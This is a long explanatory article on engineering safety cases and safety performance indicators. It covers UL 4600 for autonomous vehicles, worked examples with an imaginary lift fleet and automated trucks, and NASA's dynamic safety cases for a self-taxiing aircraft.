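# Safety performance indicators and safety cases revised by field monitoring

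## Safety cases, operational indicators and how one revises the other

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and in many industries a regulator must accept it before the system enters service. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. British law extended the practice to offshore oil after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people (Military Aviation Authority, *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*). Builders of self-driving vehicles and large AI models now write safety cases too.

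Engineers write much of a safety case before the system enters service, so a good part of it is prediction. They check these predictions with safety performance indicators, or indicators for short. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and engineers attach it to one claim in the case. When the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and someone has to reopen the argument and perhaps restrict or stop the system.

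### An argument tree for a lift door

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines claims as assertions that can be shown to be true, evidence as the facts that support them, and arguments as the reasoning that connects the two. An assumption is anything the reasoning takes as given. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

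Take a company with 2,000 passenger lifts in service. (The company and its figures are imaginary.) Each doorway has a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that reopens the door when something breaks them. It also has a force limiter, which stops the motor when the door meets resistance. Both are barriers, meaning safeguards that stop an initiating event from leading to harm. The tree for the doors is short:

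- Claim: a closing door injures someone at most once in a billion closings.
  - Claim: the light curtain misses a person or object at most once in a million closings.
    - Evidence: three million closings on a test rig without a miss.
    - Assumption: caretakers clean the lenses every month.
  - Claim: after a miss, the force limiter prevents injury in at least 999 contacts out of 1,000.
    - Evidence: force measurements with a dummy hand and arm.
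    - Assumption: whatever blinds the curtain does not also weaken the limiter.

The top claim of one in a billion is the product of one in a million and one in a thousand. If the last assumption fails, and a power fault disables both barriers at once, the multiplication is invalid.

The designers cannot prove that caretakers will clean the lenses, because the evidence does not exist until the lifts are in use. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, mark such points in the design argument and attach a separate operational argument to each. Their example is an insulin pump that is safe only for "routine use". Keeping the use routine after the sale requires patient training and regular check-ups, so the records of both become evidence. They consider current practice much weaker on the operational side than on design.

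### Why an approved case decays

Sometimes the system changes, as when the company updates the door software or a supplier stops making a sensor. Sometimes the surroundings change, as when a quiet office block becomes a clinic where many people use crutches. In other cases, an assumption was wrong from the start.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, two engineers at the University of York, is the main older work on the problem. One of its examples is a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers heed the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex. One of the argument's premises is then false, even though every component still works as designed. Nobody has changed a drawing, which would have prompted a review.

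Practical drift is a slower form of decay. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe it as a gradual loss of safety margin through trade-offs that each look harmless. An operator loosens a limit to get better service and no accident follows, which seems to justify loosening another. They compare it to drivers keeping up with traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but carries more risk.

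### Measuring a claim in service

The lift company wants an indicator for the claim about the light curtain. Every lift already logs each time the force limiter trips although no beam was broken, and each entry counts as a miss. The company divides the number of misses by the exposure, the amount of operation over which it counts them. Exposure is measured in door closings for a lift, flight hours for an aircraft and kilometres for a car. The threshold of one miss per million closings comes from the tree. A violation occurs when the measured value is on the wrong side of the threshold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, gives the formal definition of an indicator.

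Misses are a leading indicator because they measure a condition that should precede harm, while injuries are a lagging indicator because they are counted only after harm has occurred. The difference matters most when harm is rare. At 1,000 closings a day per lift, the fleet makes 2 million closings a day. If the top claim is exactly true, the company should expect one injury every 500 days, so a year without injuries is weak evidence for the claim. The company should expect up to 60 misses a month, which is enough to see a change.

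*A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012), a study for the Dutch government, covers plants that handle hazardous substances. It reports general agreement that a plant is not necessarily safe just because it has had no major accident. It also describes a long debate over which indicators count as leading, since every indicator records something that has already happened, even if only a missed detection. Bellamy and Sol advise looking for new indicators or tighter tolerances when the existing indicators are always on target.

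Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, also point out that a violated indicator means the claim is false, but a satisfied indicator does not establish that it is true. For example, the log does not record a scarf that slides between the doors without tripping the limiter.

There is less agreement on how much a reading should change confidence in a claim. In a purely verbal argument, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a year of good readings adds nothing formally. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead assign each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that sum to one. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+2), and uncertainty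 is the remainder. For a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, belief is about 0.956. They then add some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

In operation, periods without violations raise belief gradually. A violation triggers a separate step that moves belief directly into disbelief, whereas with simple counting a long clean record would outweigh a new failure. The result is therefore no longer a strict Bayesian probability. The method has so far been demonstrated only in simulation, but the asymmetry seems right for a quantity meant to give warning.

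### From measurement to action

One month the lift company counts 150 misses in 60 million closings, or 2.5 per million, so the indicator is in violation. No one has been hurt, but if the force limiter performs as claimed, the expected injury rate has risen to 2.5 per billion closings, or one injury every 200 days.

The engineers look for the cause by splitting the count by software version. The 500 lifts on a new release produced 120 of the misses, or 8 per million closings. The other 1,500 produced 30, or about 0.7 per million, which is still within their claim. Building managers had complained that doors kept reopening for no visible reason, so the new release ignores any break in the beams shorter than a fifth of a second, including one caused by a swinging walking stick. This change is a small example of practical drift.

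The next task is to revise the argument, which Kelly and McDermid divide into a damage phase and a recovery phase, with five steps in all. Engineers recognise the challenge, express it as a challenge to a particular element of the tree, and trace upwards to find which claims it weakens. Then they choose a remedy and repair the tree from the highest damaged claim down. The remedy may itself damage another branch, in which case they repeat the process. For the lifts, the damaged element is the rig test, which the company ran on the earlier software. Without that test, the claim about the curtain is unsupported, and so is the claim about injuries that depends on it.

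The argument in Kelly and McDermid's own worked example, a reactor's protection system, withstands a loss of evidence better than the lift argument. The system must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The flaw weakens support for the main claim, but the tests still support that claim separately, with more than two seconds to spare. The engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, though rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably best. The lift argument has no second line of support for the curtain and no margin, because its two lower claims use up the entire allowance of one injury in a billion.

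To recover an argument, engineers can find new evidence, narrow the conditions under which the claim applies, or weaken the requirement. Weakening the requirement deserves suspicion because it can remove a violation without improving safety. The lift company could do this by raising its threshold to 3 misses per million. To justify the change, it would need new evidence, such as tests showing that, with the limiter, only one contact in 5,000 causes an injury. Then even 5 misses per million would meet the top-level claim.

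Reassessing the safety argument does not protect passengers in the meantime, because the lift doors keep closing as before. Restricting operation changes how or where the system runs. For example, the company could slow the doors on the 500 affected lifts or keep the new release out of hospitals. A rollback restores the earlier software, which removes the new fault, but the earlier version still needs a valid safety case for the buildings it serves today. Suspension takes the lifts out of service until they meet stated conditions for resuming.

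People confuse these responses partly because one violation can call for several of them. Ratiu and colleagues describe a scale of restrictions that runs from lowering speed to grounding a whole fleet, and they treat changes to the safety case and to the system as separate branches. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), gives a sharper rule. It compares the estimated risk with the target level of safety, which is the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm per unit of exposure. If the risk has risen but remains below the target, the operator improves the weak barrier or accepts the risk. If it has risen above the target, operation stops. Under that rule, the 500 lifts stop until their old software is restored, and the other 1,500 keep running.

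Stopping does not make every system safe. ONR reminds its inspectors that much of the hazard in a radioactive waste store remains after operation ends.

How quickly the company must respond depends on how many lifts have the release, as well as on the risk from each lift. At the new rate, the 500 lifts would injure someone about every 250 days, which leaves time for a careful inquiry. If the company had sent the release to 10,000 lifts, they would injure someone about every twelve and a half days.

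The light curtain is a monitor. It covers one doorway and reopens one door within a fraction of a second. The indicator needs a month of closings from the whole fleet and does not control any door. Denney and Pai make the same distinction for a taxiing aircraft, where monitoring during the taxi is one of the barriers and indicators count how often barriers fail. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems around a safety case, requires this separation. Software that evaluates the case during operation reports whether the case is valid and must not take control. The two can still be connected, because the system may use that report to return to a safe state. Even when a monitor works perfectly, frequent interventions may be evidence of repeated failures upstream, which only a count over many operations will show.

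### The static view and the reply to it

On the traditional view, which Denney and colleagues summarise in their slides before departing from it, a safety argument should not need frequent updates, and one that needs updating after operation begins was invalid from the start. This view has some merit, because a regulator needs an approved argument to stay stable, and no data can count against a safety case if the operator may rewrite a claim whenever the data contradict it.

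A safety argument can be invalid from the start without anyone knowing. Kelly and McDermid call updating "almost inevitable" even where neither the system nor the regulations change, because the first version relies on estimates of how the machine and its operators will behave, and experience will correct some of them. If nobody revises the case after approval, it won't include those corrections and will become mere paperwork.

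The standard illustration is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, discussed the accident in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and complained of safety cases that sit on shelves and are not living documents in any real sense.

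The Nimrod safety case was wrong on the day it was approved, as the static view predicts. That is little reassurance, because Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s that had alarmed nobody. A count of leaks per flight hour, with a threshold and a link to the claim that fuel cannot reach a hot pipe, would at least have given someone a reason to check whether the claim was true.

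Ewen Denney, one of the NASA researchers, thinks it is unfair to dismiss safety cases in themselves as paperwork. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, he blames a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it", and says the case should be an active document that governs the work. The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes the safety case, which lasts as long as the aircraft, from the safety case report, which records the case's main parts at one moment. Its manual quotes Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, as saying that a safety case is not "a one-off exercise".

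Regular review is the older way to keep a safety case up to date. ONR expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap. If the lift company relied only on a ten-year review, its faulty release would injure about fifteen people before the review took place. ONR also expects routine upkeep between reviews and immediate action on any major shortfall, even if a review is unfinished. A dynamic safety case, which NASA researchers proposed in 2015, goes further by including planned rules for re-evaluating and revising the argument during operation. *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* proposes extending the principle to engineering standards, using field data to help decide which required practices to keep.

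It is hard to say how much any of this improves safety. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases of any kind are worth their cost, and most of what they found was literature reviews, interviews with practitioners and accounts of single projects.

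## Safety performance indicators in the UL 4600 standard

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it requires companies to include safety performance indicators in their safety cases. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit American standards body that now publishes as UL Standards & Engagement, developed the standard with Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of autonomous systems. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal.

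The first edition came out in April 2020 and covered light road vehicles. UL published the second in March 2022, revising the requirements for safety cases, among other sections. The third edition added autonomous trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It is the current edition and has 291 pages.

### Goals without pass marks

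UL 4600 is goal-based, meaning that it lists the topics a safety case must address and lets the company choose how. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo describes the standard as explicitly non-prescriptive about design processes and safety methods. According to UL, the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk.

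The core chapters consist of numbered clauses. The clauses contain "prompt elements", which are points for the safety case to cover. Each prompt element is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall.

UL (2023) uses snow to illustrate the approach in the scope section of the third edition. A company may exclude snow from the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate. The company must then argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk, since snow can start to fall while a vehicle is on the road. It might argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that unforecast snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for an occasional stop to be acceptable. The company can check its prediction that these stops will be rare by counting them.

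### The definition, word by word

The first edition defined indicators as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, thought this definition was so general that people were tempted to include metrics unrelated to safety. They proposed a narrower definition, and the 2023 edition uses their wording. It defines an indicator as a metric that is "supported by evidence" and that engineers compare with a threshold in order to "condition a claim in a safety case".

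A metric is a value that describes the product, its development or its operation, such as incidents per million kilometres. Koopman and Kane also include maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs and significant defects per thousand lines of code, so their definition is wider than the one in aviation, where the term covers only operation and safety management.

"Supported by evidence" means that someone has measured the value. A failure rate that engineers calculate from theory does not count.

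A measurement has to be interpreted against a threshold. For example, knowing that a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it isn't enough to tell whether the vehicle is safe. If a laser scanner covers the same area, misses one object in 1,000 and fails independently of the camera, the two together miss only one object in 100,000. If the camera is the only sensor, the vehicle misses one object in 100. The right threshold for the camera therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle and on where it drives. A threshold can also be much more complicated than a single number, such as the boundary of a safe region that combines speed, position and distance to other road users, but the comparison must still come out true or false.

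To "condition a claim" is to make it false if the comparison is false. The words "in a safety case" mean that the claim is tied to the whole argument. Under UL 4600, everything related to safety belongs in the safety case, so anything outside it is by definition unrelated to safety.

This definition excludes a metric without a threshold, because no reading could count against the claim. The camera's 1% miss rate has no threshold until someone decides how many misses the vehicle can tolerate. It also excludes a metric that isn't tied to a claim, because a bad reading wouldn't affect the safety argument. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. A company may well track this as a key performance indicator, a business measure of how well a product is doing, because passengers care about it, but it may have little to do with crashes.

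They add that jerky cornering might correlate with crashes, since both can come from sloppy control. A company that found such a link in its data could add a claim about steering control to the safety case and set a limit for jerkiness. The measurement would then become a safety performance indicator. The definition can also expose omissions. If engineers consider a metric vital to safety but cannot find a claim for it, the safety case probably has a gap.

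### What the standard requires

Chapter 16 deals entirely with metrics and indicators. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it requires a company to include indicators in the safety case, define them, collect data on metrics and violations, and use the results to improve the vehicle. One clause also covers data that do not qualify as indicators, because these data can help engineers test how well their leading indicators predict harm.

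A note in the same chapter makes it unacceptable to rely on lagging indicators alone, so a company also needs leading ones, such as the number of unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Leading indicators can be misleading, so the chapter on risk highly recommends that companies use them to estimate the remaining risk, compare the estimate with later lagging metrics, and recalibrate. If a company's near misses suggested two injuries a year and six people were injured, it would have to predict more injuries from the same number of near misses in future.

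Companies must also link indicator data to the exact version of the software or part that produced them. The lift engineers used such a link to trace most of the misses to one software release.

UL 4600 requires companies to control the risks of each software update and, when they analyse its effect on safety, to consider whether the indicators need updating too. An update can change what a metric measures. For example, a company might count how often its software classifies an object with low confidence. If a new version calculates confidence differently, the count may fall by half although the software recognises objects no better than before, and the old threshold would no longer be useful.

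The standard's chapter on safety cases also requires indicators to support evidence about aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce, and it highly recommends metrics for a company's safety culture. For perception, the standard names specific metrics. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examines the voting draft, reports that a claim of acceptable perception must be supported by at least two rates: how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist. The draft largely left the choice of further evidence to the manufacturer.

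### Why indicators should keep a safety case valid

The standard and the books about it contain many examples of indicators but often omit the reasons why collecting them should improve safety. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, wrote out this reasoning as a safety argument about the indicators themselves. Its top claim is that the company has made indicators part of its safety management and uses them to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three supporting claims cover how the company defines indicators, how it collects and analyzes them, and how it responds to them.

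The claim about definition is that the company has chosen enough indicators and maintains them properly. Lagging indicators must capture every vehicle-level incident, loss and near miss. Leading indicators must predict losses early enough for the company to react. Every important part of the safety case needs some coverage, and the company must revise the indicators when the vehicle, its surroundings or the safety case changes.

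Vehicles must then record violations reliably and send them to people who can interpret them. They look for the root cause of each violation. They also raise their estimate of the risk if a lagging indicator is violated, and work out what losses might follow if a leading indicator is violated. As with the lifts, a larger fleet leaves them less time.

The response can change the safety case, the vehicle or how the company operates it. For example, the company can add indicators to the safety case for hazards that nobody had foreseen, or update the vehicle's software and retrain its machine-learning components on new data. It can also restrict operation in proportion to the increase in risk, from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet. A intermediate option is to use geofences, which are boundaries on the digital map, to keep vehicles out of certain areas. If a part wears out sooner than expected,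 it makes sense to shorten maintenance intervals.

### Violations and clean records

Violating a safety performance indicator shows that the claim it monitors is false, but a record with no violations doesn't confirm the claim because some cases can go unrecorded, like the scarf that the lift's log could not record. For a self-driving car, there can be enough unrecorded cases to reverse the result.

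Suppose a company claims that a camera misses at most 1% of pedestrians. No one in the vehicle counts the people the camera misses, so the company compares it with the vehicle's radar and laser scanner. The vehicle logs a miss when both of these detect a person and the camera does not. Let *n* be the number of pedestrians detected by the camera or by both other sensors, and *m* the number of these that the camera missed. The vehicles also pass *h* pedestrians whom the camera missed and the other two sensors did not both detect, so these misses are not logged. The measured miss rate is *m*/*n*, while the true rate is (*m*+*h*)/(*n*+*h*), which is never lower.

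With 10,000 registered pedestrians and 80 logged misses, the measured rate is 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold. If the vehicles passed 50 more people undetected, the true rate is about 1.3% and the claim is false. As long as the radar and the laser scanner are right about the people they report, the measured rate cannot be higher than the true rate, so a measured rate above 1% means the claim was false for the period the company measured. Whether the claim is false in general depends on how much of the excess could be due to chance.

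Koopman and Kane describe a satisfied indicator as supporting its claim, which is fair as long as "support" means less than proof. They also warn that an indicator can be true for a long time before it turns false. Herd and Heinemann quantify the uncertainty that remains when an indicator is satisfied. Their cone detector is in violation in any video frame where it misses at least half the nearby traffic cones, and they evaluate frames in windows of ten. With their formula, ten frames without a violation give a belief of 10/12, or about 0.83, and an uncertainty of 0.17. The uncertainty shrinks as more windows are evaluated. In one short night-time run, it stayed noticeably high because the run produced too little data.

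However, their simulator tracks the position of every cone, so it records every miss. On a real road *h* is unknown, and belief would grow partly because some misses went unrecorded. A company that uses such a method in service should first estimate how many misses its log leaves out, for instance by having people review a sample of the video.

### Indicators about the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues then raise eleven objections to their own argument. The most basic is that roads are so varied, and safety cases so large, that no set of indicators may be enough to reveal when the case has stopped being valid. Another is that leading indicators may give too little warning, so that people are hurt before engineers have understood the data. The response may also come too late or fail.

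The researchers propose to watch for signs that an objection has come true, using eight indicators about the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. They do not claim to refute the objections in advance. One meta-SPI detects losses that occur although no lower-level indicator was in violation, which means coverage was insufficient. Another detects new violations of an indicator that occur before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones. A third detects violations that continue after the company has deployed its remedy.

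In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) sketch a safety argument for automated trucks that run between logistics hubs and must not operate in heavy snowfall. Two of its claims are that a truck correctly recognises heavy snowfall and that it then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. They suggest one indicator for each claim: how often the truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall, and how often the manoeuvre succeeds.

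In a hypothetical example, an operator with 50 such trucks records a violation whenever one drives for more than a minute in heavy snowfall, according to roadside weather stations, without starting to pull over. Each truck does this about once in 3,000 days, so the fleet produces about one violation every 60 days. Engineers need three weeks to find the cause of each violation, so they usually finish before the next one occurs.

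The operator then expands to 500 trucks. The trucks are no worse than before, but a violation now occurs every six days, and about three more occur while the engineers are still working on the first. The meta-indicator for unfinished analyses is in violation. Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate contingency measures at this point, because the operator no longer understands its data quickly enough to act on them. The operator decides to keep trucks in the depot whenever heavy snow is forecast.

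If violations continue because some snowstorms arrive without a forecast, a different meta-indicator shows that the restriction is too weak. The operator must tighten it at once, and may have to ground the fleet. Suppose instead that a truck slides off the road in heavy snow, 30 kilometres from the nearest weather station. No violation preceded this loss, so the indicators have a gap. The operator could close it by adding an indicator, perhaps one for wheel slip.

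The meta-indicator for unfinished analyses is the most useful of these because it can warn a company before anyone is hurt. It also measures the organisation, which the other indicators do not. The one for coverage is much weaker because it reveals a gap only after a loss. That makes it a lagging indicator, and by then the objection has already proved correct. A related meta-indicator compares higher and lower claims within the safety case. It can reveal a gap without an accident, but only if the higher claim has its own indicator. Ratiu and colleagues present the set as an incomplete starting point and have not yet validated it.

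### Deriving indicators from the argument

A company can also look for gaps before its vehicles go into service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers mostly choose what to monitor by judgement, or monitor whatever data are available. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy start from the safety case instead. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, the engineers ask what could defeat it in operation. Before deployment, they write each answer into the argument as a hypothetical challenge, together with the counter-evidence that would make the challenge true.

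For each item of counter-evidence, the engineers then decide what to monitor, which criterion to judge it by and what the trigger value is. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate this on the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. The table gives four of their nine results.

| Part of the argument in doubt | What the company monitors | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in testing |
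| The test cases represent real operation | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| The test vehicle represents the vehicle on the road | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Any report of a modification |
| The development process was sound for this software | Version of the detection software | A version that nobody has approved |

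Most of these are not failure rates. A new sensor can invalidate the test results even when the detector has missed nobody, and a company that monitored only misses would not notice. The method also gives each monitor a documented purpose, because each one addresses a specific challenge to a specific claim. It cannot find a challenge that none of the engineers thought of, so it only reduces the coverage problem. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present a simplified illustration and leave trials by independent engineers to later work.

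When a trigger fires, the company should assess the impact, starting with every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger. The cause may be a weak detector, a region that differs from the test area or a badly chosen trigger. If the company can rebut the challenge, it adds the rebuttal to the argument. For example, it might show that a second, different sensor still detects the pedestrians the first one misses. Otherwise, it limits where or how fast the vehicles drive, or grounds them.

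This seems to contradict Ratiu and colleagues, who hold that every violation refutes a claim. The difference depends on which claim the threshold belongs to. Suppose the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and the safety requirement allows 3. The trigger is then 2.2. If the fleet records 2.5, the claim that the detector performs as it did in testing is false, and no rebuttal can change that, but the claim that it meets the safety requirement may still be true. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy deliberately set the trigger below the limit so that the company has time to investigate while the vehicles still meet the requirement. This is good practice, but it is then important to record which of the two claims has failed.

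The method is also easiest to abuse through rebuttals. For example, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the rebuttal that the trigger fired in unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. This may be true, but a company reluctant to restrict its service can say it about almost any incident. Because the rebuttal has to go into the safety case, an assessor can at least see how often the company has relied on it.

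Loba and colleagues describe a similar choice after the root cause analysis. In early commercial service, they expect some violations to require only recalibrating assumptions or thresholds, since the first values were partly guesses. Other violations require changing the argument's structure. If the trucks often fail to recognise heavy snowfall, the operator may have to narrow the operational design domain or change the sensors, and the argument must then change too. Recalibration carries the same danger as raising the threshold for the lifts.

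Loba and colleagues also insist that the argument should never be invalid while vehicles are in service. Taken literally, this is impossible for a company that learns from violations, because a violation means a claim is already false. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy offer a practical way to come close. While engineers look for the cause, the company restricts the vehicles' operation and rewrites the safety case to match, stating the limits in its top claim. The company can still defend this narrower case.

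### What the standard leaves to the company

UL 4600 requires a company to set thresholds but does not specify their values. The third edition excludes from its scope the question of how much risk is acceptable to society, along with other legal, policy and ethical issues. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the creator of the safety case is even responsible for defining what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore use the same indicator with thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and both could conform to the standard.

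UL 4600 covers whether a vehicle transmits data correctly to human supervisors or remote operators and responds properly to their commands, but not whether those people can control the vehicle safely. A company that depends on remote driving has to support that part of its safety case by other means, and it needs indicators for the people as well as the vehicles.

The main check on the company's choices is assessment of its safety case, by both the development team and an independent assessor. Since the second edition, the independent assessor has had to examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form. This assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The company does not have to publish anything. In *Frequently Asked Questions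 for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), Koopman explains that the assessment report states how far the company conforms, without disclosing the contents of the safety case. Outsiders may therefore know that a company has thresholds without knowing what they are or how often its vehicles have crossed them.

The company must also decide who acts on a violation. None of the clauses that Ratiu and colleagues list specifies who must stop the fleet or how soon. They argue that the operations, safety and development teams need clearly defined responsibilities, but they do not rank the teams. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy think someone must at least be responsible for combining the monitoring data. For self-driving cars, the data may be spread among manufacturers, fleet owners, independent workshops and private owners, possibly in several countries, so a workshop that finds a misaligned camera may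 not know that many other cars have had the same fault.

Herd and Heinemann's method lowers confidence as soon as a violation occurs, but they suggest that companies could wait to act until the drop has lasted for a set period or number of observations. Otherwise a fleet might stop and restart with every noisy reading. The waiting time should be shorter when the possible harm is greater, and the company should set it before the first violation, when nobody knows what a stop would cost.

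A usable rule might require the head of safety to withdraw the vehicles from that city within 24 hours if missed pedestrians exceed the threshold for two weeks in a row, without needing the consent of the head of operations. It would also specify what evidence the company needs before the vehicles return. A company can conform to UL 4600 with a much vaguer rule. The standard is also voluntary, so unless a law or contract requires it, a company that ignores its own indicators violates only its own commitment. Regulators can stop a fleet against the company's will, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the permits of the robotaxi operator Cruise.

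## NASA's dynamic safety cases and the autonomous taxiing example

A violated indicator shows that a claim in a safety case is false, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the system has become. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have worked for about a decade on connecting safety cases to measurements taken in service. More recently, they have also worked on using those measurements to revise estimates of accident risk. Their most detailed example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

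### The 2015 proposal

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA Ames and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. Their paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, describes a four-step cycle in which engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in the safety argument, monitor them in service, analyse the data to update their confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the safety case or the system.

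For the lift company, one source of uncertainty is the assumption that caretakers clean the light curtain lenses every month. The company could monitor this through its maintenance log. If 300 of the 2,000 lifts had no cleaning entry for the past two months, the engineers would have less reason to believe the claim about missed objects, so they would send out cleaners or change the argument.

The proposal also automates part of the response through update rules in the safety case, each of which pairs a condition with an action. When an assumption fails, one rule deletes every branch of the argument that depends on it. Another rule assigns an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a branch drops too low.

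For the lifts, the deletion rule would remove the rig test, because the test provides little evidence about lifts with dirty lenses. The claim about missed objects would then have no support. Deletion is fast and hard to overlook, but it removes too much, since the test still applies to the 1,700 lifts with clean lenses. An engineer given an inspection task could limit the loss of support to the other 300, but might take several days to get to it.

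### Software that renews its own evidence

Engineers can automate the whole cycle if the claims are numerical and the system can adjust itself. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called ENTRUST.

One of their prototypes is an underwater vehicle that collects ocean data with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. In a simulated mission, one sensor slows from four readings a second to one. With its existing settings, the vehicle would then take only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller puts the new rate into a mathematical model of the vehicle and checks all 147 combinations of speed and active sensors. From those that meet the requirements, it picks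 the one with the best balance of energy use and speed. The vehicle switches to a different pair of sensors and accelerates from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second.

Before launch, the engineers leave gaps in the safety argument for facts they cannot know, such as how fast each sensor will work. The controller fills these gaps with the results of its latest check, so every change of settings produces a new version of the safety case. If the controller finds no acceptable combination of settings within two seconds, it stops the vehicle. The engineers verify this fallback in advance because it must work however the sensors perform.

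ENTRUST can specify who acts and how quickly with unusual precision because its claims stay fixed. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct. The controller can therefore obtain new evidence that the underwater vehicle takes 20 measurements per 10 metres, but it cannot detect whether 20 is too few. The researchers tested the method on this vehicle and on a currency-trading system, using simulated changes in both cases.

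### An aircraft that taxis itself

In their 2024 paper, Denney and Pai point out that linking indicators to an argument shows which claims may have failed but doesn't explicitly show how the risk has changed. They therefore also link indicators to a model of how accidents happen.

The aircraft, which Denney and colleagues had already used in their 2023 slides, has a camera on its wing. A neural network uses the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading error, and a controller steers using these estimates. The accident to prevent is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Denney and Pai work through one set of conditions, in which the aircraft taxis at 25 knots (46 km/h) on a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility and no crosswind.

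A bow tie diagram shows the routes to the accident, with causes on the left, loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. The example has two causes. The controller can malfunction and steer the aircraft away from the centre line, or the runway markings can be invisible to the camera. Either can take the aircraft beyond its permitted distance from the centre line, and it can then run off the side of the runway.

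Four barriers help keep the aircraft within the permitted distance: runtime monitoring, redundancy, a controller failover and a perception failover. The perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far. If all four fail, emergency braking is the last barrier before an overrun.

A risk matrix categorizes each accident by a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). Barriers move the overrun from category 4A, a medium risk, to 4D, a low risk, which Denney and Pai treat as the level the regulator has approved.

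Denney and Pai's illustrative target level of safety is one overrun per million taxi operations. They divide this target among the causes and barriers so that each has its own threshold, which an operator can check much sooner than the overall target. An operator that used the overall target directly as a threshold would need about a million operations to learn anything.

### Practical drift on the runway

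The example is meant to show practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margin. A busy airport wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, it seems reasonable to let the neural network stay engaged a little longer after the aircraft starts to wander. The aircraft then enters states that the safety case prohibited, but nobody treats them as violations as long as nothing bad happens.

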